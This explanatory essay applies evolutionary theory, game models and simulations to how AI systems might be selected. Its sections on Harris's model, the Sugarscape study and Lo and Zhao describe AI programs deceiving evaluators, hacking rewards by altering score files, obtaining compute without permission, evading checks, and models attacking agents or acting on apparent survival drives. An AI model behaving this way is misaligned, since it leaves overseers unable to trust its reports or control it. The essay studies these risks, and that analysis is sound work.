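This is a version of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, also from 1930. Among the bookkeeping agents with no checks, the variance is 0.01, and average fitness rises from 1.1 to about 1.109. Variance can't be negative, so under these conditions average fitness never falls. It stops rising when all the remaining variants are equally fit.

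As Frank explains, Fisher's idea concerns only the part of the change that selection causes. Other changes can outweigh it, so evolution does not always improve a population. When the developer retrains half of the rule-breakers' copies, average fitness falls from 1.1 to about 1.055, although selection alone would have raised it.

Anyone who wanted honest bookkeeping would welcome that fall in fitness. A rise in average fitness may be good or bad for the people who use the agents.

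### Traits that cause copying and traits that come along with it

The covariance in the Price equation doesn't show why a trait goes with high fitness. *The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022) lists the possibilities: the trait may raise fitness, high fitness may increase the trait, or some third factor may increase both. Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, distinguishes selection *for* a trait from selection *of* a trait. There is selection of a trait if individuals with it are fitter on average, but selection for it only if the trait causes them to reproduce more. For example, a heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Animals with hearts are fitter than animals without them, so there is selection of both pumping and thumping, but selection for pumping only.

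Sober also describes a toy that sorts marbles through round holes. If all the round marbles happen to be red and the square ones are other colours, only red marbles fall through. The toy still selects for roundness, because a green marble would also fall through if it were round. Price describes a similar case, in which a prospector collects rocks because they visibly contain gold. If gold and silver occur together, the prospector will also collect silver without ever recognising the silver.

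Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini objected that natural selection has no mind, so it can't distinguish between two traits that always occur together. Sober replied that the traits differ in their effect on reproduction, which an experiment can reveal. For example, biologists could stop a heart's pumping without stopping its thumping, or the reverse. If two genes always occur together, biologists can disable each separately, then both, and see which change reduces survival.

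People who choose AI systems have intentions, but those intentions don't determine which traits they select for. A manager may intend to choose the most accurate agent but respond to its confident tone instead. The manager is then selecting for confidence, and accuracy spreads only to the extent that it correlates with confidence. A developer could separate the effects of the two traits by changing one at a time, in a trial like the one for models that hide their mistakes.

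Such experiments are easier with software in one respect, because a developer can give thousands of customers identical copies. But changing one trait alone may be hard. Biologists call it *pleiotropy* when one gene affects several traits, and retraining a model to sound less confident might similarly make it answer fewer difficult questions. The developer would then have to measure both changes before deciding which one made customers leave.

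### Measuring the direct effect of each trait

When an experiment isn't practical, statistics can partly replace it. Lande and Arnold (1983), in *The measurement of selection on correlated characters*, showed biologists how to use multiple regression to estimate how fitness changes with one trait when the other measured traits stay the same. According to Svensson (2023), in *Phenotypic selection in natural populations*, they proposed measuring selection in response to Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin's well-known criticism that biologists split an organism into separate traits and made up a story about the advantage of each.

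One of their examples used records from the 1890s to compare house sparrows that died in a winter storm with those that survived it. Larger birds did worse. An increase of one standard deviation, the usual unit for how much individuals vary, lowered relative fitness by between 0.27 and 0.52, depending on the measurement. Among bugs that Arnold collected on the shore of Lake Michigan after another storm, longer wings lowered fitness but a larger thorax, the middle part of the body, raised it. These opposite effects would not have shown up in a comparison of overall size.

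The same method could separate flattery from usefulness in AI models. Suppose researchers score many models on both traits, in standard deviations, and find a correlation of 0.5 between the scores. Flattery has a covariance of 0.2 with relative fitness and usefulness has 0.4, so both seem to help a model spread. But because flattering models tend to be useful, some of the credit that flattery gets belongs to usefulness, and the reverse. If *F* and *U* are the direct effects of flattery and usefulness, then

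0.2 = *F* + 0.5*U*

0.4 = 0.5*F* + *U*.

The solution is *F* = 0 and *U* = 0.4. In this imaginary market, flattery spreads only because it accompanies usefulness, so a developer who removed it without making the model less useful would lose nothing.

Slightly different figures would change the conclusion. If flattery's covariance with fitness were 0.35, its direct effect would be 0.2, and customers would be rewarding flattery itself. If the covariance were 0.1, the direct effect would be about −0.13. Flattery would then put customers off, but selection would still make it more common because useful chatbots also tend to flatter more. Only observation of released chatbots can show which case is closer to reality.

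Biologists call the total association between a trait and fitness the selection differential, and the trait's direct effect on fitness the selection gradient. The lecture notes *Selection on multiple characters* define the differential as a trait's average after selection minus its average before, which is the change that the covariance in the Price equation measures. *Reproductive success of captively bred and naturally spawned Chinook salmon* estimated differentials and gradients for the salmon's body size and arrival date, using a separate regression for each trait to get the differentials and a single regression with both traits to get the gradients.

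Regression can't allow for a trait that nobody measured. If the researchers had scored flattery alone, they would have credited it with an effect of 0.2. *Water availability as an agent of selection in introduced populations*, a study of when a small flowering plant blooms, included the number of branches for this reason. A study of AI models would need to include price, and probably advertising and whether a model comes preinstalled on phones. Even then, the result would be weaker evidence of a cause than a good experiment. Svensson notes that biologists still argue about what these regressions show about causes.

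A trait that selection favours may not increase in the next generation. Lande and Arnold treated selection and inheritance as separate processes, as breeders do. For a single trait, the breeder's equation is *R* = *h*²*S*, where *S* is the selection differential, *h*² is the fraction of that difference that offspring inherit, and *R* is the resulting change in the trait's average. If *S* is 0.2 and *h*² is 0.5, the average rises by 0.1. If developers gave every new model its manner from scratch, customers' taste for flattery this year would affect next year's models only if the developers noticed it and acted on it.

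### When AI systems design their successors

People have so far chosen both which agents to copy and how to change them. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), Kenneth Harris of University College London considers what would happen if AI systems designed their own successors and people decided only how much computing power to give them. Harris starts from standard models of biological evolution, in which the fittest variant doesn't always win. If small mutations ruin a very fit variant, it can lose to a less fit one that tolerates them. Experiments with viruses have confirmed this effect, known as "survival of the flattest". By the same reasoning, a model whose skills survive retraining might outlast a better one whose skills don't.

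Mutations in DNA are usually small and random, and later mutations can roughly reverse them. But an AI might design a successor that has little in common with it, and later systems would be very unlikely to return to the old design. Harris therefore arranges all possible programs in a tree, with branches leading from each program to the successors it might design. Each branch has a fixed probability, and branches never rejoin. Humans can't control what a program designs, but they decide how much computing power its successors receive. This amount is the program's fitness.

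Average fitness needn't rise in this model. If the tree has only one branch, along which each program designs a single successor slightly worse than itself, fitness can fall towards zero because there are no alternatives to select from. Harris points out that a capable AI might design a worse successor if a temporary loss were a necessary step towards a later gain.

A program's long-run success depends on how well its whole line of descendants does, so its immediate success can be misleading. Suppose program A has a fitness of 2 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1.5. After one round, A's line is twice as large as B's. After three rounds, B's line is ahead by 2.25 to 2, and it keeps growing while A's stays the same size. Harris calls the long-run growth factor per round the *lineage exponent*, which is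 1 for A's line and 1.5 for B's.

Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest level any program can reach if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance, such as one in ten, of producing a "locked" copy. A locked copy is as fit as the original and produces only copies of itself. Locking therefore ensures that the population keeps a good design even if everything else the program designs is worse. The fittest locked lines then outgrow the rest. For example, over twenty rounds a line with a fitness of 1.9 grows more than a hundred times as much as a line with a fitness of 1.5. Developers could do something similar by saving good versions and continuing to run them.

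If programs merely have some chance of designing a successor at least as fit as themselves, long-run growth can't fall below a certain level, but average fitness may rise and fall forever. Locking also doesn't guarantee a uniformly fit population if fitness has no upper limit. A new program may be so successful that its offspring vastly outnumber all the older lines, and many of those offspring may be unable to reproduce.

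High fitness benefits people only if it goes along with usefulness. Harris shows that, under the locking conditions, the expected benefit settles at the level typical of the fittest programs, provided that it changes smoothly with fitness and the possible harm is limited. The limit on harm matters for safety because, if one badly misaligned program could cause a catastrophe, the danger would remain even if such programs made up a tiny and shrinking share of the population.

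### Selection for deceiving evaluators

Harris then considers human evaluators who give more computing power both to programs that are really capable and to programs that deceive them. In this version of the model, the rewards for capability and deception add together, a program can have any amount of either, and neither trait affects how the other is inherited. Under the locking conditions, the population ends up with as much of both as any program can reach.

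Suppose capability can add up to 10 units to a program's fitness and deception can add up to 3. The most capable honest program has a fitness of 10, and an equally capable deceiver has 13. If both pass on their traits unchanged, the deceiver's line grows 30% faster in every round and is about fourteen times as large as the honest line after ten rounds. Selecting strongly for capability doesn't remove the deception, since the fittest programs have both.

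This argument assumes that deception raises a program's fitness without reducing its capability. If each unit of fitness gained through deception reduced capability by two units, the fittest program would be completely honest. In the example with fitnesses of 10 and 13, selection would also turn against deception if evaluators caught more than three in thirteen deceivers, or about 23%, and cut off all computing power to those they caught.

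As a different remedy, Harris proposes awarding computing power on objective, automated criteria, such as scores on well-defined computing tasks. A program would then gain nothing by impressing a human evaluator. Harris accepts that this wouldn't prevent reward hacking, in which a program finds a way to score well without doing what the people who set the task wanted. For example, a program might alter the file that records its score. The false score would then mislead people who relied on it to judge the program's ability.

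Objective criteria also suit some kinds of work better than others. A computer can check whether a proof is valid or how fast a program runs, but honest legal advice or a wise choice of research project is much harder to test automatically. If developers reward only what they can test, selection won't preserve the qualities they leave out, and will work against any that lower the score. Objective criteria are therefore most promising where the test captures nearly everything people want from the system.

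The model leaves out many things that could change these results. Its programs don't communicate, form alliances or adapt their designs to what competitors and humans do, and separate lines can't merge or borrow each other's code. Humans don't respond to the programs' behaviour. These omissions make the model too optimistic in some ways and too pessimistic in others. A program that could study its evaluators might learn to deceive them more quickly, but evaluators who discovered a deception could change how they award computing power.

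Harris also assumes that humans keep control of the computers. If AI systems could obtain computing power without permission, even a perfect test of usefulness wouldn't fully determine which programs spread. Fitness would also depend on how good a program was at getting and keeping computing power, and a forecaster would have to work out from scratch which traits helped with that.

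## Toy models: games and simulated creatures

Hendrycks made his case without a formal model, and the economist Tyler Cowen objected in 2023, before Harris's theory appeared in 2026. In a Marginal Revolution blog post, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, Cowen pointed out that evolutionary biology and economics are full of models and asked why Hendrycks had reached such extreme conclusions before building one. He wanted any such model to assume that people copy and recommend the AIs that please them, so early AIs will evolve to please us. He also wanted it to assume that people can reward AIs for good work, as an employer does with a worker whose effort is hard to observe, and can stop investing in AIs that shirk.

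A *toy model* is a simplified game or simulation that shows what follows from its assumptions. Its builder has to decide who meets whom, what each side gains and what gets copied. Writing this down exposes mistakes that are easy to miss in prose. For example, in the rule that altruism spreads if *r* > *c*/*b*, *r* can stand for relatedness and *c*/*b* is the cost–benefit ratio. Hendrycks reverses the rule, requiring the cost–benefit ratio to exceed relatedness. Humans and AIs are hardly related at all, so his version would allow AIs to make sacrifices for us at almost any cost–benefit ratio. The correct rule still supports his conclusion that kinship won't protect us, but putting numbers into the formula would have revealed the mistake.

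A model can't show that its assumptions are true, and the same limit applies to Cowen's side. The claim that "AIs will evolve to please us" is also a verbal argument, and in Harris's model, an AI can please its evaluators by deceiving them.

### The hawk–dove game

The best-known toy model of aggression grew out of a 1973 paper by the biologist John Maynard Smith and George Price. Two animals of the same species compete for a prize that adds *V* to the winner's fitness, and each follows one of two strategies. A "hawk" fights until it wins or gets hurt, while a "dove" makes threats but retreats if the other animal attacks.

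When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning *V* or suffering an injury that costs *C*, so each averages (*V* − *C*)/2. A hawk that meets a dove takes the whole prize and the dove gets nothing. Two doves get *V*/2 each on average. If a share *p* of the population plays hawk and animals meet at random, the average payoffs are

hawk: *p*(*V* − *C*)/2 + (1 − *p*)*V*

dove: (1 − *p*)*V*/2.

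The hawk's payoff minus the dove's is (*V* − *pC*)/2. Hawks therefore do better than doves when their share of the population, *p*, is below *V*/*C*, and worse when it is above. The share of hawks settles at *V*/*C*, or the population becomes all hawks if the harm from an injury, *C*, is less than the value of the prize, *V*.

When winning adds 2 to a player's payoff and injury subtracts 6, one third of players play hawk at equilibrium. If injury subtracts only 1, all of them do. If the first game also subtracts 1 for every hawkish move, whoever the opponent is, the hawk's advantage over the dove becomes −3*p*, where *p* is the share of hawks. This is negative whenever there are any hawks, so they disappear.

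| Prize | Injury cost | Penalty for a hawkish move | Share playing hawk | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0 | One third | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | All | 0.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | None | 1 |

In the game where all the animals play hawk, each earns half of what it would if they all played dove. Selection still favours hawks, because a lone dove among them would earn nothing.

All three games involve competition and selection, and only their payoffs differ. People who argue from a story about animals assume particular payoffs without noticing. Someone who pictures AI agents as rival stags assumes a prize that only one can have, some risk of injury and no penalty from customers or courts. Picturing them as cleaner fish requires equally specific assumptions, which are reassuring.

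Suppose instead that two firms' agents compete for a client, and that a hawkish agent sabotages its rival's work. The injury could be minor, because deleting one running copy does little harm if the developer still has the file. It could also be severe, because one scandal might end the contracts of every copy. The penalty for sabotage depends on what the client notices. If the client punishes only half of the hawkish moves in the third game, the average penalty is 0.5 and one sixth of the agents play hawk.

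### Extortion and generosity

Animals in the hawk–dove game don't remember earlier fights, but firms and their agents often deal with each other many times. The usual model for such repeated dealings is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. They earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator nothing. In a single round, defecting earns more whatever the other player does, but in a long series each player can respond to what the other did before.

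Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that some simple strategies can force an opponent to accept an unfair share, which researchers had generally assumed was impossible. One of them cooperates with probability 11/13 if both players cooperated in the last round, 1/2 if only it cooperated, 7/26 if only the opponent did, and never if both defected. Over a long series, whatever the opponent does, this player's gain above the mutual-defection payoff of 1 is three times the opponent's. The opponent does best by always cooperating, but then earns about 1.91 while this player earns 3.73. An opponent that keeps adjusting its behaviour to raise its own score will probably end up always cooperating.

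A strategy that beats its opponents doesn't necessarily leave more copies of itself, so this need not be bad news for anyone hoping that selection will favour decent agents. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, examined populations in which players copy successful strategies and found that "generous" strategies do best in all but very small populations. A generous player rewards cooperation, punishes defection only mildly, and never scores more than its opponent.

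Stewart and Plotkin used a version of the game in which a cooperator pays 1 to give the other player 3, so mutual cooperation earns 2 each and mutual defection earns nothing. Suppose an extortioner always gets three times its opponent's score, and a generous player ensures that for every unit its own score falls below 2, its opponent's falls 0.6 below. When the two meet, the extortioner gets 1 and the generous player gets 1/3, the only scores that satisfy both conditions.

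| | Earnings against an extortioner | Earnings against a generous player |
|---|---|---|
| Extortioner | 0 | 1 |
| Generous player | 1/3 | 2 |

An extortioner wins its match against a generous player. But a generous player earns more than an extortioner would against either kind of opponent, so generosity spreads in a large population. This is because generous players do well when they meet each other, while extortioners do badly when they meet their own kind. In a population of just one extortioner and one generous player, only their own match counts, so the extortioner comes out ahead.

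Stewart and Plotkin ran simulations that allowed any strategy based on the previous round. Except in very small populations, play stayed near the most robust generous strategies more than a hundred times as long as chance would predict. Their forgiveness is limited. In a population of 100, a player using such a strategy resists replacement only if its opponent loses at least 0.51 units for every unit the player loses.

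Stewart and Plotkin (2014), in *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games*, then changed another assumption, letting the payoffs evolve along with the strategies, and found that cooperation could collapse. In one version, cooperation starts with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, and each further unit of cost adds 1.25 units of benefit. Raising the cost to 9 therefore raises the benefit to 13. Mutual cooperation then earns 4 instead of 2, so cooperators gain from raising both. But the benefit falls from three times the cost to about 1.4 times, and defectors take over.

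Cooperation survives if mutations raise the benefit without raising the cost. If exploited cooperators can also recover part of what they lose, cooperation first collapses, and the payoffs then take the same order as in hawk–dove. Most players end up taking turns cooperating.

Anyone who cites these games in a forecast about AI has to explain which assumptions apply. It matters how many agents compete to be copied, whether the same agents meet repeatedly, whether they can change how much they give up by cooperating, and whether humans are among the players. The generous strategies succeed because they do well with each other, so their success doesn't resolve Hendrycks's worry that AIs will cooperate among themselves and leave humans out.

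### Parasites in Tierra

In these games, the researchers decide in advance what a player can do. The ecologist Thomas Ray wanted to see what abilities would evolve without being specified in advance. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer that he stocked with a single 80-instruction program that only copied itself. Its descendants competed for processor time, which Ray compared to energy, and for a memory that held 60,000 instructions, which he compared to living space. Occasional errors altered the programs. Selection was blind, because nobody scored the programs or picked winners.

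Ray hadn't expected the variety of programs that evolved. Shorter programs took less time to copy. According to Messenger, a University of Delaware magazine, the smallest had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor. Other programs lost the instructions for copying and ran a neighbour's instead. These parasites multiplied until they ran short of hosts. Some hosts became immune, and some parasites evolved a way around the immunity. "Hyper-parasites" then exploited the parasites by taking over their processor time. Programs that could reproduce only in groups appeared later, followed by cheats that exploited the groups.

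Tierra is good evidence for one of Hendrycks's claims, that exploitation can arise in software without anyone designing it. Its parasites were selfish in the biological sense, but they had no motives, since each was a program of only a few dozen instructions.

Ray's design still determined which kinds of exploitation could evolve. Each program could write only to its own block of memory, but it could run other programs' instructions. Parasites of this kind couldn't have existed without that permission. Ray observed that the operating system and instruction set determine whether programs can become predators, parasites or partners. He also invented a programming language that tolerates random changes, because almost any random change to ordinary machine code breaks it.

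Programs in Tierra didn't have to be useful to anybody, so Tierra is more informative about programs that copy themselves outside human control than about products that customers choose. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry accepts it as a real case of evolution without human criteria but stresses that it took place in a sandbox, a closed environment that programs can't leave. Ray had built the simulated computer partly because self-copying programs that evolved on real machines might be hard to eradicate.

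### Honest and deceptive robots

Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, selected the winning robots themselves and varied the selection rule. The robots, simulated for most of the experiment, searched an arena three metres square for food. A food source and a poison source both gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only at close range. Each robot could also switch on a blue light that others could see. Producing the light carried no penalty, but showing others where the food was could put a robot at a disadvantage, because only eight of the ten robots in a colony could feed at once.

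A simple neural network with 30 connections controlled each robot, and the robot's genes set the strength of those connections. The robots started with random genes and had to evolve all their behaviour, including how to move. A robot gained one point for every twentieth of a second it spent at the food and lost one for every twentieth of a second at the poison. Each population had 100 colonies and evolved for 500 generations.

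The researchers compared four arrangements and ran each one 20 times. Each colony had either ten clones or ten unrelated robots, and the parents of the next generation were either the 200 best individuals or all the robots from the 20 best colonies.

| | Best colonies reproduce | Best individuals reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| Colonies of clones | Helpful signals | Helpful signals |
| Colonies of unrelated robots | Helpful signals | Deceptive signals |

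When clones lived together and the best colonies reproduced, robots learned to flash near the food in 12 runs and near the poison in the other eight. Both systems worked, but colonies that marked the food scored higher on average, at about 260 against 197. Once either system was well established in these colonies, it stayed, because a robot that changed its signals or its response would have disrupted communication.

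When unrelated robots competed as individuals, they flashed far from the food and drew others away from it. Their colonies did worse than colonies whose blue lights the researchers had disabled. Yet robots in 17 of the 20 runs were still attracted to blue light. Floreano and colleagues suggest that early robots flashed at random and crowded around the food, so approaching blue light was a good way to find it. Robots that flashed away from the food then exploited this habit. The attraction weakened over the last 200 generations.

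The experiment is more informative than a list of honest and deceptive animals because the arrangements differed only in relatedness and the level of selection. Both factors may have counterparts in AI. Copies of one model are clones, and a company can judge a team of agents by its joint result or rank the agents individually. The robot results suggest that ranking unrelated agents individually is riskier when they compete for something scarce, and a company could test this.

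But the helpful robots were honest with their own colony. The arena had no equivalent of a customer or supervisor, so the result doesn't rule out a team of AI copies that signal honestly to each other and still mislead the people they work for. The food was also crowded in all four arrangements. If all ten robots had been able to feed comfortably, a robot would have gained less by sending the others away.

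### Language models in a world of energy and death

Unlike Floreano's robots, language models are trained on a great deal of text about animals, so putting one in an artificial world raises a new difficulty. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in a world based on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation in which simple agents gather food on a grid.

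The grid was 30 squares by 30. Moving used 2 units of an agent's energy, staying put used 1, and reproducing used 150. Finding food added 50. An agent that ran out of energy died. Agents could also send messages, share energy, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. Their instructions included these rules but no command to survive.

In Masumori and Ikegami's simulation, agents reproduced without being told to when food was plentiful, and their numbers grew exponentially. The researchers tested this with one model, GPT-4o-mini, and interpret this growth as a sign of an intrinsic drive to reproduce. But the instructions required each agent to choose one of six actions at every step, and reproducing was one of them. An agent with plenty of energy that chose at random would also reproduce, about once every six steps.

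In one set of trials, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83% of trials. When Masumori and Ikegami added one sentence telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%.

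The percentages are all multiples of one sixth, and the reported averages also fit six trials per condition. If there were six, GPT-4o went from five attacks in six trials to one in six. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 8% of the time, so the effect of the sentence is plausible but uncertain.

In another test, the researchers told agents to fetch a treasure. GPT-4o always complied when the route was safe, but only 33% of the time when the route led through poison that the instructions described as deadly. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time in both conditions. An agent that refuses to cross may be protecting itself, but it may also reason that it can't bring back the treasure if it dies.

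Masumori and Ikegami see evidence of "genuine survival instincts", and they suggest that GPT-4o attacked less in the game because it no longer took the threat seriously. The same result fits a model that continues whatever kind of story its prompt sets up. The instructions included references to dying, killing and reproducing, a list of each agent's parent and descendants, and a request for its "thoughts and feelings". In one printed example, a well-fed agent wrote about keeping its "colony" viable, although its instructions didn't mention a colony. Masumori and Ikegami trace the behaviour to survival reasoning in the models' training text, which makes it imitation of human text.

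The researchers checked whether the word "kill" was responsible, and agents behaved similarly when the instructions said "eliminate" or only "attack". But those versions kept the energy, death and offspring. A stronger check would keep all the numbers and change the setting. For example, agents could manage accounts that close when the balance runs out, and they could close a neighbour's account and take its money. If GPT-4o closed accounts as often as it attacked in the original, the animal setting would matter less than it seems to.

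Whatever caused the attacks, it wasn't selection. Some agents left more offspring than others, but every agent in a run used the same unchanging model with the same basic instructions, so no inherited tendency to attack could spread. The Sugarscape study tests how existing models behave in a setting that resembles the conditions that made animals fight.

### Building human choices into the model

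Researchers can also put language models under real selection without an animal story. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) had populations of 20 agents answer arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. All the agents used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their standing instructions. An agent that ran out of money left the market. To replace it, the researchers took the instructions of one of the five most profitable agents and had the model rewrite them with some variation.

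Agents earned 100 units for every answer. In one market, they lost 500 units for each wrong answer, so they had to be right at least 80% of the time to avoid losing money. In the other, there was no penalty for wrong answers, but agents paid 1 unit for each token (a short piece of text), so they lost money on any answer longer than 100 tokens.

| Market | Accuracy in first round | Accuracy in last round | Tokens in first round | Tokens in last round |
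|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No selection | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The agents never learned the rules of their market or how well they had done, so they could not have chosen strategies to suit it. In the market that charged for tokens, selection favoured brief answers, and accuracy fell because the model needs to write out its working to get long multiplications right. Agents' accuracy correlated with their token use at 0.82. In Sober's terms, there was selection for brevity and selection of inaccuracy, which came with it.

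Pilgrim and colleagues also ran populations without selection, removing two agents at random each round and copying others at random. Accuracy still appeared to rise, though with only ten runs the change could be due to chance. Rewriting instructions may therefore tend to make them more thorough. Without this comparison, readers might credit selection with the whole rise to 94%.

In Pilgrim and colleagues' model, agents multiply by satisfying whoever pays, which builds in Cowen's first assumption. In the market that charged for tokens, the customer never checked the answers. Real customers who need correct sums would notice if accuracy fell to 10%, but might not notice a similar decline in work that is harder to check, such as legal research.

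*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) offers the kind of mathematical model that Cowen asked for. An "aligned" copy of an AI spends some of its resources on helping people, while a "self-directed" copy spends everything on making more copies. If all AIs benefit equally when people prosper, selection works against helping, because helpers have fewer resources left for copying themselves and gain nothing extra in return. To persist, helpers need some advantage that self-directed copies don't get.

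In Lo and Zhao's model, the advantage comes from disasters. Copies of one AI model share the same weights and often the same computers, so a single failure can disable many of them at once. If people then restore the copies that helped them, helping improves a copy's chance of surviving such a failure.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that in nine years out of ten, a self-directed copy leaves two copies and a helpful one leaves one. In the tenth year, a failure disables all of them, and people restore only the helpful ones. A line of purely self-directed copies dies out at the first failure, and a line of pure helpers never grows. A line does best when a fifth of its copies help. Such a line grows 1.8-fold in each normal year and shrinks to a fifth in the bad one, ending the decade about forty times as large as it began.

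This result depends on people choosing carefully. If they mistakenly restore more than about 18% of the self-directed copies, the line does best with no helpers. Lo and Zhao find similar thresholds in their full model, both for how accurately people choose and for how well AIs can restore themselves. Choosing carefully also takes effort, and everyone shares the benefits, so people may leave it to others. Even if selection favours some helpfulness, it may not be enough for humans to survive.

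Penalties are less straightforward here than in the hawk–dove game because, when people judge AIs imperfectly, a stronger penalty gives AIs more reason to look aligned or evade checks. Lo and Zhao find that real compliance spreads only if penalties are strong enough to discourage self-direction but not so strong that evasion becomes the better strategy.

Their model makes both Cowen's optimism and Hendrycks's pessimism conditional. It doesn't show that people would restore AIs selectively after a failure. A company might restore everything it sells, in which case helping would bring no such advantage.

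### Testing a toy model

Anyone can test a toy model by changing its assumptions one at a time. A conclusion that holds across a wide range of payoffs, population sizes and copying rules deserves more confidence than one that depends on a single number. Searching for the smallest change that reverses the result is especially useful, because it shows what we most need to know about the real case. In the first hawk–dove game, that change is a penalty equal to half the prize.

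Each part of the model also needs a counterpart in AI that somebody could measure. For the hawk–dove game, the list might look like this:

| Part of the game | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Prize | Extra copies that customers run after an agent wins a contract |
| Injury cost | Copies lost when two agents damage each other's work |
| Penalty | How often customers detect sabotage, and how much business they then withdraw |
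| Random meetings | Whether agents or their owners can avoid a known saboteur |
| Copying of success | How quickly customers and developers switch to the better-paid version |

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes *intensity of selection*, the last item in the table, as how quickly agents learn from successful peers, or how quickly users and developers adopt and replace them. The paper treats it as crucial for predicting outcomes. Under the copying rule that Stewart and Plotkin used, a player who compares itself with another earning 1 unit more adopts the other's strategy 73% of the time if selection is strong, and 52.5% of the time if selection is a tenth as strong. A market in which customers sign long contracts may be closer to weak selection. If a part of the model has no measurable counterpart in AI, as with an agent's "energy" in Sugarscape, the result may not carry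 over to AI at all.

A single run of a simulation, like a single species, is enough to show that something could happen. A forecaster who claims that it will happen also needs evidence that real conditions match the model's and will keep matching them for long enough. Repeating the simulation doesn't provide that evidence, because every run makes the same assumptions.

Toy models are most useful for refuting claims that something must happen or can't happen. The hawk–dove game with a penalty is a counterexample to the claim that competition always produces aggression, and Tierra is a counterexample to the claim that software can't become exploitative unless a programmer makes it so. A counterexample doesn't have to resemble the real world in any other respect, because a claim about what must always happen is supposed to hold in simple worlds too.

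## Animal breeding as a rival comparison

In real animals, as in a toy model, competition needn't produce aggression. Only some domestic dogs become parents, and in many breeds people have chosen the gentle ones to breed from. Boudry and Friederich argue that AI models are more like these dogs than like lions, because people decide which models to keep and copy.

Boudry and Friederich use *domestication* to mean that humans control a population's reproduction. By this definition house cats are only partly domesticated, since most of them choose their own mates. A population that escapes human control becomes *feral*. A domesticated creature needn't be tame, and Boudry and Friederich warn against equating "domesticated" with "safe". If an army selected AI systems for skill at killing, those systems would be domesticated, as fighting dogs are.

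### Two meanings of natural selection

Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks's argument depends on an unnoticed change of meaning:

1. AI development involves variation, inheritance and differences in fitness, so AI undergoes natural selection.
2. Natural selection tends to produce selfish creatures.
3. So AI will tend to become selfish. *(Faulty step)*

The first premise is true if "natural selection" is meant in the minimal sense. The evidence for the second premise comes from wild animals, which evolved under blind selection. Dogs meet the minimal conditions as fully as lions do, but many breeds became meek and obedient under selection by people. The conclusion therefore follows only if selection in AI is blind, or if selection by people has the same effects as blind selection.

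Hendrycks gives two reasons for ignoring the distinction. The first is Godfrey-Smith's remark that artificial selection has no theoretical importance within biology. That is right if we are asking whether a population will evolve. Darwin relied on the same point in *On the Origin of Species*. He began with breeders who select methodically, went on to people who improve their animals without meaning to, and then turned to nature. According to *The concepts of “domestication” and “artificial selection” and their significance* (Alvarez Tostado Reyes, Juárez-Barrera and Bueno-Hernández, 2026), he meant this as a generalisation from breeders' evidence and not just as a helpful comparison. But Darwin also wrote that humans select for their own good and nature for the good of the creature, so anyone predicting which traits will spread needs to know which kind of selection is happening.

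Hendrycks's second reason is better. He thinks competition leaves the people in charge of AI with little real choice. A greyhound breeder who has to win races to stay in business may likewise breed for speed even if it harms the dogs. But that breeder has no reason to produce dogs that attack their trainers. Competition pushes people towards whatever their customers reward, so Hendrycks still needs to show that customers reward selfish AI, or can't recognise it.

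### How Darwinian is AI development?

Godfrey-Smith proposed that evolving populations can be more or less Darwinian, and that we can compare them along several scales, which he called "Darwinian spaces". Boudry and Friederich use the idea to compare AI with populations in the wild:

| Scale | Typical wild population | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Random mutation and sex | Often deliberate changes by engineers |
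| Size of changes | Mostly small | Sometimes a complete redesign |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | From many sources, including competitors' products |
| Selection | Blind | By people who can foresee some of the effects |

In every row of the table, AI development is further from the standard case than lions are, but most of these differences aren't reassuring in themselves. Bacteria also take genes from unrelated bacteria, which helps them acquire antibiotic resistance quickly. In Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, Rob Brooks describes how an AI might similarly find and adopt code that helped it replicate. Large redesigns make a slow build-up of selfishness less likely, but one redesign could introduce a harmful trait all at once. The case for expecting docile AI therefore depends almost entirely on the last row.

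Boudry and Friederich test that row against other dangerous technologies. Airlines compete fiercely, and flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety and regulators enforce it. After a bomb destroyed a Pan Am aircraft over Lockerbie in 1988, the security failures that came to light helped bankrupt the airline. Nuclear power also became safer, although critics had expected competition to erode its standards.

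These cases show that competition does not always make technology more dangerous, but an air crash is hard to hide and investigators can usually find its cause. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI differs from nuclear reactors in two ways. A reactor has a few well-understood ways of failing, whereas a general-purpose AI could cause harm in ways that no regulator has listed. Engineers also understand reactors much better than neural networks. They argue that neither difference makes selection favour selfishness. That is true, but both make it harder for people to select against selfishness if it arises in some other way.

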